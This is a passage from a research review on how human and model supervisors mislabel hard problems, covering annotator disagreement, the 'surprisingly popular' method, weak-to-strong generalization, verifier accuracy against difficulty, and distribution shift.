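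Chew and colleagues tried to separate the sources of disagreement using 500 of the contested MNLI questions. Four annotators labeled each question and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues took the label with the most favourable judgments as the consensus and counted any other label as an error.

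They then estimated how much the log-odds of error varied. The standard deviation was 0.74 across questions, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across trials. The typical error rate was 18%. It rises to 32% on a question one standard deviation harder than average, to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average, and to 22% on a trial one standard deviation worse than average.

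The figure for questions is the most reliable of the three. The figure for annotators comes from only four people, so another four might give quite a different spread. For the "trials", Chew and colleagues scored the same labels twice, once against the consensus alone and once also considering whether the explanation made sense. The 0.22 therefore reflects a change in the scoring rule and can't show how much a person's answers vary from day to day.

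Ambiguous questions had about nine times the odds of error, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 35% instead of 6%. Much of this is circular, because a question counted as ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one of its labels valid. Suppose three annotators choose "neither", the fourth chooses "definitely correct", and all four later stand by their labels. The fourth annotator's label counts as an error because it departs from the consensus, and the question counts as ambiguous because she stood by that label. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity comes from the annotations and that the result is descriptive. Features computed from the text alone, such as sentence length and shared words, had almost no power to predict errors.

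The result reversed when Chew and colleagues counted as errors only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves. By that standard, ambiguous questions had about two thirds the odds of error of other questions. The standard deviation between questions was almost zero, at 0.05, while the standard deviation between annotators was 1.19. They conclude that this task is closer to one where people hold different but coherent readings than to one with a single truth. That seems right for a case like falling to safety under a parachute. The same inference would be a bad one for a hard mathematics problem, because someone with a firm misconception will also stand by her answer two months later. Chew and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that stable camps among annotators may simply be specialists and novices.

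Showing labelers each other's reasons is a better test. Pointing out the overlooked error should settle most of the disagreements between the Open Proof Corpus judges, but probably not a disagreement about whether a picture can prove a theorem. A fluent argument sometimes persuades people of a wrong answer, so an experimenter should also check that labelers move toward the same answer whichever side argues first.

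If a question has several defensible answers, the spread of labels is more informative than the most common label. For example, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on human disagreement, uses ChaosNLI to test whether a model's probabilities match the spread of human labels.

### Wrong answers that most people give with confidence

None of these methods can detect a question with one right answer that nearly everyone gets wrong, because annotators rarely disagree about it. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) set out to collect such questions by having 41 students answer 105 two-option general-knowledge questions, some chosen because they mislead people. On 35 questions at least 28 students chose the right answer, and on 13 at least 28 chose the wrong one. The other 57 had no clear majority.

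On the 13 misleading questions, students were right 22.9% of the time but reported an average confidence of 69.2%. Two students picked at random would agree on such a question about 65% of the time, nearly always because both were wrong.

Confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy either. On the 35 questions that most students got right, they were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. On the 13 misleading questions, 29 of the 39 students who could be compared were surer of their wrong answers. Students also chose the wrong answers faster on these questions. Koriat reports that people who see a question again are more likely to repeat a majority answer than a minority one, so asking the same person twice would tend to confirm the mistake. The pattern held for both the more and the less knowledgeable halves of the students, so recruiting the better scorers would not have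 removed it.

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports the same reversal in 16 experiments, on tasks that included judging lengths, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. In a new test, 120 students answered 62 questions that most of them got right and 62 that most got wrong. Accuracy was 69% on the first set and 31% on the second, but average confidence was 70% on both. Confidence was lowest on questions where students split about evenly and rose as accuracy approached either 0% or 100%, as agreement does in the table above.

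His explanation is that people draw on a common pool of clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind point the same way. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports that most people wrongly believe Los Angeles is west of Reno. Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast, and California is west of Nevada, so the obvious clues favour the wrong answer. If 70% of the clues in the pool favour the wrong answer, and each person thinks of three and goes with the majority, 78% of people will answer wrongly. All three clues will agree for 44% of those people, but for only 12.5% of the people who answer correctly. The people who are wrong will therefore feel surer on average, although everyone reasons the same way.

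Questions that most people get wrong are rare in everyday life, because the clues people use there have mostly proved reliable. When Koriat drew pairs of European countries at random and asked which had the larger population or area, students were right almost 80% of the time. He notes that it is easy to write questions on which people do no better than chance, but much harder to find many on which they do reliably worse. Still, in three experiments on predicting other people's preferences, beliefs and attitudes, most students got the same 7% to 17% of the items wrong, even though he had not looked for such items.

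This is reassuring for ordinary labeling. It is less reassuring for research problems, where labelers' intuitions come from easier material and have had little chance to be corrected. These experiments did not address whether misleading questions become more common as problems get harder, since they sorted questions by how many people got them right.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

If only a minority of annotators know the right answer, an experimenter may still be able to find it without an answer key by asking one more question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

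Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect to be outnumbered. The yes voters expect almost everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share of yes votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" surprisingly popular, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted.

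Prelec and colleagues use two simplified questions to show why votes and confidence aren't enough to identify the correct answer. In both, 67% of people vote yes, yes voters are 67% confident, and no voters are 83% confident. The questions differ in how people would vote if the truth were otherwise, which everyone in the model is assumed to know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
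| Would vote yes if it were the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Would vote yes if it were not | 67% | 17% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Actual yes vote | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

People don't know which of the two cases is true, so their predictions of the vote fall between the results expected in each case. The actual vote matches the result expected in the true case, so comparing it with the predictions shows which case that is. If two questions have the same votes and confidence but different correct answers, any rule that uses only votes and confidence will get one of them wrong.

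Across 490 real questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, with reductions of 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. It also helped with the prices of artworks. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to price an unfamiliar one above that. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

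A related method from Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, combines people's probability estimates with their predictions of other people's estimates. It outperformed the existing methods they tried on 500 problems, each with two possible answers, at five levels of difficulty. This is encouraging for harder labeling tasks, but the overall result doesn't show that the advantage held at the hardest level.

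Prelec and colleagues prove that, with a large enough panel of ideal reasoners, the method picks the answer best supported by the panel's evidence. This could be valuable to a supervisor. Suppose 70% of a panel accept a flawed proof and predict that 90% will accept it. The other 30% have found a subtle gap and predict that 75% will miss it. The average prediction is 85.5% acceptance. Actual acceptance is lower, at 70%, so the method correctly rejects the proof.

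The method works less well when people can't predict each other's answers. Those who find the prediction too hard tend to guess an even split, which pulls the result back toward the majority vote. This may be why the gain on general knowledge questions was small. For 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% in the other studies.

The method can also overturn a correct majority. If 30% of the panel believe in a flaw that isn't there, and people predict on average that only 20% will reject the proof, rejection is surprisingly popular and the method wrongly chooses it. This can happen with real people when a mistaken minority proudly believes it knows something others don't. With more than two possible answers, the simplest version of the rule can fail even when everyone reasons ideally. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021)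 constructs a case with three possible answers in which the most surprisingly popular one is false, whichever member of the crowd makes the prediction. For multiple-choice questions, Prelec and colleagues instead use the predictions to identify the people who put the highest probability on the correct answer.

On research problems, the method is most likely to fail because nobody on the panel has the missing evidence. If no referee has noticed the gap in a proof, they all accept the proof and expect the others to accept it too. Their votes then match their predictions, so the method cannot detect the error.

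## Weak models as labelers and verifiers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to study how people could supervise future models far more capable than themselves. In its experiments, run at OpenAI, a small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model. Anthropic's newer *automated alignment researchers* study addresses the same problem.

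### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues split a set of questions in half and trained a small model on the correct answers to the first half. The small model then labeled the second half, and a large model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 80% with correct labels. If the large model scores 70% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. On 22 yes/no language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, large models usually recovered about a tenth.

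The paper says less about how the accuracy of weak labels changes with difficulty. It describes good performance on easy examples and poor performance on hard ones as a natural type of "systematic" error, because a strong model could learn to reproduce the pattern. This sense of "systematic" is looser than the one used so far, since it includes a labeler that guesses at random on every hard question, even though pooling many such labelers could still recover the right answers.

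One of the paper's difficulty measures would also give a misleading accuracy curve. It ranks a question by the smallest model that, along with every larger model, answers it correctly. Suppose there are four models, and only the second smallest gets a question wrong. The question then gets the third model's difficulty level. The second model must be wrong on every question at that level, since any it got right would rank lower, and right on every question at the two levels below. The definition alone would make its accuracy drop from 100% to 0% in one step. Burns and colleagues used the measure only to choose training questions, where this does no harm.

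The weak models' confidence was typically well calibrated. Even so, training only on the 5% to 20% of labels with the highest confidence helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and not when accuracy was 70% to 80%. Discarding low-confidence labels also removes most of the hard questions, so the student has fewer of them to learn from.

Label accuracy was a poor predictor of how useful the labels were. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors but in different places. When the errors fell at random, students often kept improving throughout training, but when they fell on the longest questions, students soon learned to repeat them. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the weak label into each question, so that the student only had to copy it. The student recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% in the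 ordinary version of the tasks. In a related mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student's performance depends mainly on the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and on stopping training before the student overfits to the weak labels.

### Fifteen models checking one another's answers

The most detailed accuracy curves for model verifiers come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had every model both write answers and check them. The problems came from 12 existing sets:

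| Domain | Problems | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, from grade school to olympiad level | 2,347 | open-ended |
| College-level knowledge | 1,196 | mostly ten options |
| Reasoning in ordinary language, including GPQA Diamond | 901 | three or four options |

Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models and used it to sort the problems into four equal groups. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the answer key.

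In all three domains, verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct answers as problems got harder, with no sign of a threshold. The rate at which they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. In mathematics, Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave one verifier two quite different sets of instructions, and its acceptance of correct answers fell with difficulty under both.

Verifiers seem to reject correct answers because they compare them with their own solutions, which can be wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that the bags end up with matching contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a colour and returning either one makes the bags match. A small model answered this correctly, but GPT-4o counted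 only one of those two balls, calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a solving mistake of this kind, according to another model that read its explanations. The cause of the rest is less clear.

As with human checkers, the answers a verifier accepts can become less reliable as problems get harder, even if it rejects the same share of wrong answers, because more of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose a verifier rejects 70% of wrong answers at every difficulty, and accepts 95% of correct answers on easy problems and 60% on hard ones. If the model it checks is right on 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 93% to 33%.

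The flat trend may also result from two effects that cancel out. Nearly all the wrong answers to easy problems come from weak models, whose mistakes are easier to spot, but strong models also get hard problems wrong, which should make rejection rates fall with difficulty. However, a verifier that cannot solve a hard problem will often arrive at a different answer from the one it is checking, so it will tend to reject both right and wrong answers. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to plot the rejection rate against difficulty for each answer-writing model separately.

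Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Like the other 15 models, they accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but unlike the others, they also rejected more of the wrong ones. Leading models now commonly reason at length, so these two may be a better guide to current verifiers, although two models from one family are a small sample.

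### The writer's skill

How often verifiers rejected wrong answers depended much more on which model wrote the answer than on how hard the problem was. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared the models only on problems that each had gotten wrong at least once, so harder problems do not explain the gap. The pattern held for nearly all verifiers and in all three domains.

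A verifier could often spot the weaker writers' mistakes without solving the problem. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that choosing 2 and an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A verifier can reject this solution because it contradicts itself. Strong writers more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reasoned consistently from there. Among 98,782 wrong solutions, the share with self-contradictions, basic slips or no final answer fell as writers got stronger.

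Errors in the answer key would exaggerate this result. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer may be counted as wrong, and a good verifier will accept it. But every writer answered the same problems, so these errors can lower the rejection rate by at most the percentage of keys that are wrong. They could explain the whole drop from 68% to 17% only if more than half of the keys were wrong.

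The result is a problem for using weak models to supervise strong ones, because strong models' mistakes are the hardest to catch. It also suggests that a single curve of verification accuracy against problem difficulty may not be enough, since a verifier tested on a weak model's answers could do far worse on a strong model's answers at the same level of difficulty.

### When a better verifier doesn't help

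Models that solve more problems generally make better verifiers, but how much better depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured verifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores 50%.

On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, with pass rates between 10% and 30%, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. For example, on problems with pass rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet the two verified about equally well. On hard problems in the other two domains, solving ability made almost no difference.

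On hard language-reasoning problems, verifiers scored below 50%. This can happen when a verifier solves the problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. It also accepts half of the wrong answers, because half the time it has picked the same wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%.

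More generally, let p be the share of problems the verifier solves, and let s be the chance that, when the verifier and the writer are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If a correct answer always matches a correct verifier's own, then

share of correct answers accepted = p

share of wrong answers rejected = p + (1 - p)(1 - s)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and it is below 50% whenever p is less than s/(1 + s). If wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, this threshold is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one third with three options, a quarter with four and a tenth with ten. The verifier therefore checks answers worse than chance when it also solves problems worse than chance. On open-ended mathematics problems, two wrong answers rarely match by luck, so s is close to zero and balanced accuracy almost never falls below 50%.

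If models make the same mistakes, both s and the limit are higher. For example, a verifier that solves 40% of three-option problems does better than chance. But if it gives the same wrong answer as the writer 80% of the time when both are wrong, it accepts 40% of correct answers and rejects 52% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is then 46%, which is worse than chance.

### Difficulty measured by the verifiers' own failures

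The 15 models used to define which problems were hard were then used as verifiers. If a verifier accepts correct answers mainly on problems it can solve, some of the decline in acceptance comes from how difficulty was defined, as it did for the labelers whose own errors determined difficulty.

Averaging 64 attempts per model removes luck that varies between attempts, but not errors that a model repeats every time. Suppose 15 models each pick one of three options at random on a problem and stick to it on all 64 attempts. On about 40% of such problems, at most four models will be right. The average pass rate on those problems will be 27% or less, so they will count as hard, and the 15 models will be worse than chance at solving them and therefore at checking answers to them. A sixteenth model that guessed the same way on the same problems would be right a third of the time and score 50% as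 a verifier. Below-chance verification on hard language problems could therefore come partly from the way Zhou, Xu and colleagues chose those problems.

They ran two checks that help with this. In mathematics, they tested Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was not among the original 15, and it also accepted more correct answers on easier problems. They also ranked problems without an answer key, by sampling eight answers to each from the small model Qwen2.5-3B and measuring how much they varied. A problem scores 0 if all eight answers agree, 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1 if all eight differ. The main trends stayed the same.

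The decline in acceptance is therefore probably real. The below-chance result is less certain, because the test with the new model covered only mathematics. The measure based on variation can also mistake a hard problem for an easy one, because a problem counts as one of the easiest if Qwen2.5-3B gives the same wrong answer eight times.

### Random within a model, shared between models

Studies of model errors seem to disagree about whether errors on hard problems are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their error into two parts:

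error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations, and used reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This share rose especially sharply when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than its median on the same problem. On easy tasks, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger models, but on hard tasks its share stayed the same or rose with size.

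The result concerns the variable share of the error, so the repeated part can grow even as that share rises. For example, if error rises from 10 units on short tasks to 50 on long ones, and the variable share rises from 30% to 60%, the repeated part grows from 7 units to 20. Reasoning length is also only a rough measure of difficulty, because a model may reason at length about an easy problem that needs many steps.

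Nor does a high variable share mean that pooling will recover the right answer. If one scores answers to a four-option question by squared error, the variable share of a model's error is

(1 - sum of the squared shares of all four options) / (2 × share of wrong answers)

The table applies this to three invented models.

| Runs giving the right answer | Runs giving each wrong answer | Variable share of error | Most common answer |
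|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 60% | right |
| 40% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 40% | wrong |
| 30% | 36%, 17%, 17% | 52% | wrong |

In the last row, most of the error comes from variance, yet a vote over many runs would still give the wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues confirm that pooling several runs reduces variance, but the bias remains.

Other studies compare different models and emphasise how much their errors overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of similarity between models and applies it to question-by-question results from public leaderboards. As the title suggests, it argues that capable models are alike, which weakens the case for using one to check another. This claim is about the models' capability and leaves open whether their errors overlap more on harder questions.

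A medical genetics benchmark gives a little evidence on hard questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) asked five models from different companies 100 four-option questions, each in English and Turkish. The models got 977 of the 1,000 answers right. On each of the five questions with two or more errors, every model that erred chose the same wrong option. Errors clustered in questions that needed several steps of probability reasoning or depended on facts that had changed.

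There were only 23 errors. Seven questions had one error each, three had two, and two had five. On a question with two errors, the wrong answers may match because one model gave the same answer in both languages, or by chance, since two random wrong answers match a third of the time. The two questions with five errors are better evidence. Each model answered a question only twice, so at least three models must have erred on each. Three models that picked wrong options at random would all agree one time in nine, and would do so on both questions about one time in 81. These two questions therefore suggest a shared cause, but the study defines the "hardest" questions as those with the most errors, and two questions can't establish a trend.

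A model's answers can vary a lot between runs even when its errors overlap heavily with those of other models. Suppose that on a hard four-option question, every model answers correctly in 40% of runs, picks one tempting wrong option in 50%, and picks each of the other two in 5%. Two runs of the same model give the same answer only about 42% of the time, so the model looks erratic, and about half of its error is variable. But when two different models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 71% of the time. Because the models share the same distribution of answers, asking a second model is no better than running the first one again, and a large enough vote picks the tempting option either way.

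The two kinds of study also measure different things. In the genetics test, each model answered once per language, so the test could barely detect variation between runs. Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same model, so their split counts as bias both errors that every model makes and errors peculiar to one model. To measure both variation between runs and errors shared across models, an experimenter would run each of several models many times on every question, find each model's most common answer, and count how often those answers are the same and wrong.

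By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their weak supervisor's errors, even though they had trained on them. But most of the tasks were yes/no, where a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. The result therefore shows that larger students corrected more of the supervisor's errors, not whether two models that are both wrong would choose the same wrong answer out of several.

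### Labels by majority vote

When people who train models have no answer key, they often collect many answers to each question and use the most common one as the label. This removes scattered errors. In the genetics test, a vote over the ten responses to each question would have been right on 98 questions and tied on two, while single responses were right 97.7% of the time. The accuracy that voting can reach is lower on harder material. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on contest mathematics, voting stopped helping much after 16 attempts, with most of the labels still wrong.

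The effect of voting also depends on whether the votes come from one model or several. If 30% of the models always solve a mathematics problem and the rest never do, voting over one model's attempts doesn't change its accuracy, and voting across models finds the right answer only if the models that fail disagree with each other.

Some systems use a verifier to discard bad answers before voting. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tried this with three sizes of Gemma 2 and found that filtering made up for a weaker labeler on easier problems but not on hard ones. After filtering, the smallest model came close to the largest on problems with pass rates above 90%, and the middle one came close on those with pass rates of 70–80%. The largest kept a clear lead at 30–40%. The pattern held for both single answers and majority votes.

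Whether filtering answers with a verifier corrects a wrong vote depends on how often the verifier accepts the most common wrong answer. Suppose 30% of answers are right and 36% share one wrong answer. A verifier that accepts 60% of the right answers and 30% of the shared wrong ones leaves 18 right answers for every 11 shared wrong ones, and the vote becomes correct. If the verifier instead accepts 83% of the shared wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with wrong solutions from the strongest writer, 30 of them remain for every 18 right answers, and the vote is wrong by a wider margin than before filtering. The verifier is also likely to make a mistake that many writers make when it solves the problem itself.

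### Judging research proposals

These results all come from questions with a definite answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where the only available answer key is the opinion of experienced researchers.

A model wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters reported strong confidence. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion, 68% for the confident scores afterwards and 77% for the final 92 pairs. The scores compared for this last figure often came from two different people, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

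The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the others scored within two standard errors of 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general tasks. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the models are hard to rank.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a random guesser's score is 5.2 percentage points, so a score has to fall to about 40% to be reliably below chance. The threshold is probably lower in practice, because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. A model that misjudges one of those proposals may get several pairs wrong at once, which makes scores vary more than they would with 92 independent comparisons.

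The same caution applies to the 60%. A guesser would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten independent guessers would do so is about one in three. The gap between 60% and the researchers' 77% is better evidence that the model judged less accurately than they did, though the 77% is an estimate from few pairs.

Some of Fable 5's errors may be systematic. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. If those are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. They suggest that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the prompt when both address the same one. A model with that bias would repeat the mistake on every run, so a vote would not remove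 it. But 18 pairs is a very small sample, and it is easy to find an odd-looking subgroup after the fact.

TASTE is of little use for measuring how accuracy changes with difficulty, because its filters removed the pairs on which researchers were unsure or gave similar scores. Models may do even worse on those pairs, but there would be no reliable answer key to score them against. A model that disagrees with the existing key may be right, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work.

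### Whether weak models fail like people

Experiments with weak models can teach us about human supervisors only if the two fail in similar ways, and the evidence for this is mixed so far. Burns and colleagues compared human difficulty levels, GPT-4's judgments of which question was harder, and the confidence of weak models. The three matched better on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, but they were sometimes easy for small models because they contained more context. In chess, puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

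As verifiers, people and models also seem to make different errors as problems get harder. The models in *Variation in Verification* rejected more correct answers. The people who checked answers of graded difficulty rejected no more answers on hard questions than on easy ones, although more of the answers were wrong. An experimenter who replaced those people with a typical verifier from the 15 models might correctly predict a decline in accuracy but misidentify the main danger. Both people and models, however, catch fewer mistakes when the model that wrote the answer makes its mistakes look convincing, whether because it was trained on human approval or because it is more skilled.

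Weak supervisors also usually differ from human labelers in how they are trained. Burns and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of correct answers from the same set of questions, including hard ones. This training can correct some of the model's systematic errors, and it probably helps explain why the model's confidence was well calibrated. People who judge research proofs have had far less feedback of this kind, because nobody knows the answers to many of the hardest questions. Experiments with weak models may therefore understate how systematic human errors become at the limit of what people know.

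Burns and colleagues acknowledge that weak models' errors may differ from those people will make when they supervise superhuman models, and they suggest checking their results with third-grade pupils as the supervisors. The contest records of the Mathematical Association of America allow an easier test, because they show how many students chose each wrong option. An experimenter could run a weak model a few hundred times on each question and compare its choices with the students'. On the question about removing red balls from a bag, for example, most of the students who erred chose the same wrong option. A weak model that was right equally often but spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options would be a poor substitute for the students.

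## What each pattern of error implies for covariate shift and concept shift

When a model is trained on a supervisor's labels for easy problems and then tested on hard ones, two things change at once. The problems are different, and the model's answers are now judged against the true answers instead of the supervisor's. These changes are easy to confuse, so we need some notation to separate them.

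### The true rule and the supervisor's rule

Let x be a problem, including everything the supervisor can see of it. The true rule, p(y|x), is the probability that y is the correct answer to x. For most mathematics problems, this probability is 1 for one answer and 0 for the rest. The supervisor's rule, q(label|x), is the probability that she gives x a particular label. The distributions E(x) and H(x) describe how often x appears among the easy problems and the hard problems, respectively.

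*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) defines covariate shift as a difference between two settings in the distribution of x, and concept shift as a difference in the distribution of y given x. By these definitions, moving from easy to hard problems always involves covariate shift, because E and H differ. It also involves concept shift only if one of the rules changes.

The true rule p doesn't change, and the supervisor's rule q need not change either. Suppose she labels 95% of sums correctly but only 35% of yes/no questions about research proofs. The same function q can produce both accuracies, just as a thermometer with one fixed calibration curve can be accurate at 20 degrees and read low at 90. Her falling accuracy shows that q is further from p on hard problems, but it doesn't show that q changed.

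*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap between q and p as a shift in which the problems stay the same, but the training labels follow q and the test labels follow p. The paper calls this "posterior drift", and it is concept shift by the definition above. Training a student model on the supervisor's labels for easy problems and testing it on hard ones therefore involves both a covariate shift from E to H and a concept shift from q to p. The concept shift matters little on easy problems but may matter a great deal on hard ones.

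The ticks from the teacher's assistant fit this description. A ticked research proof may be much less likely to be correct than a ticked sum, but the chance of a tick can still be a single fixed function of the full text of the problem and answer.

### Checking whether the supervisor changed

Sometimes q does change. The hard problems may go to different people, as METR's long tasks did, or the same person may label them with less time. An experimenter can detect this only by comparing labels on the same problems. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) base a method on this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. In one example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They split such a drop into steps by estimating accuracy on the kinds of people common to both states.

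The same arithmetic works for a supervisor. Suppose she is right on 95% of easy problems, 70% of medium ones and 35% of hard ones. If an old batch is half easy and half medium, and a new batch is half medium and half hard, her accuracy falls from 82.5% to 52.5%, a drop of 30 points. Moving from the old batch to medium problems alone accounts for 12.5 of those points, and moving from medium problems to the new batch accounts for the other 17.5. She scores 70% on medium problems in both batches, so none of the drop comes from a change in q. If she had scored only 60% on the medium problems in the new batch, the total drop would have been 35 points, and 10 of them would have come from a change in q.

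This calculation is impossible without shared problems. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* instead pairs each problem in one set with nearby problems in the other and averages the differences between their label distributions. This average is well defined, but it measures something different. Suppose the paired problems are yes/no questions with the same correct answer, and a supervisor is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 35% on the hard ones. The supervisor's labels then have a concept shift of 0.6, even if q is one fixed function, while the true rule's labels have a concept shift of zero. Whether falling accuracy counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on the definition, so anyone who reports such a shift needs to state theirs.

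### When the model can't see what makes a problem hard

The argument that q is one fixed function holds only if x includes whatever makes the problem hard. If the student's inputs leave that out, q can appear to change when only the mix of problems has changed.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that learns to predict heart disease from features such as obesity in the general population. The model is then applied to recent smokers at a rehabilitation centre, where the relation between obesity and heart disease is different. If the data had included smoking, the relation between all the inputs and heart disease could have stayed the same.

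Difficulty can play the part of smoking. Suppose the student's inputs contain enough to work out the correct answer but don't reveal whether people find the question hard. The supervisor is right on 95% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, so the student sees

share of correct labels = 0.95 × share of easy questions + 0.35 × share of hard questions

When the share of easy questions falls from 90% to 10%, the share of correct labels falls from 89% to 41%. To the student, the supervisor has gone from mostly right to mostly wrong, although she would label any individual question just as she did before. Reddy and colleagues show more generally that when a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the labels, a change in that variable alone can produce covariate shift and concept shift together.

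The x in these definitions can be the full problem text that a language model reads, which omits nothing, or the model's internal representation of the problem. A small model's representation may not distinguish a subtle trap from a routine question. An experimenter can test for this omission by adding a difficulty score to the inputs. If the apparent change in q disappears, the omission caused it.

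Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, model weak supervision using a hidden variable of this kind, which determines how a question gets answered. The mix of its values changes between the strong model's original training and the new task, for which a weak supervisor provides biased labels. They prove that training on those labels doesn't recover the right rule, however many labels there are, and that having the strong model correct the labels first doesn't recover it either. Another procedure would recover the rule, but they consider that procedure impractical. These results depend on their assumptions, and other theories of weak supervision make different assumptions and reach more hopeful conclusions.

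### Three bands of difficulty

Suppose a set of yes/no questions has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, and the supervisor correctly labels 95% of the easy questions, 70% of the medium and 35% of the hard. Within each difficulty level, every question has the same chance of being labeled correctly. A flexible student with unlimited data learns the most common label for each kind of question. That label is correct for easy and medium questions, so the student scores 100% on them, but it is wrong for hard questions, where the student scores 0%.

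Training a student only on easy questions avoids the reversed labels, but the student then has to carry its skill over to harder questions. The table compares the options, using invented figures for partial carry-over.

| Training labels | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bands | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Easy only, no carry-over (guesses elsewhere) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
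| Easy only, partial carry-over | 100% | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| Easy and medium, partial carry-over | 100% | 100% | 60% | 87% |

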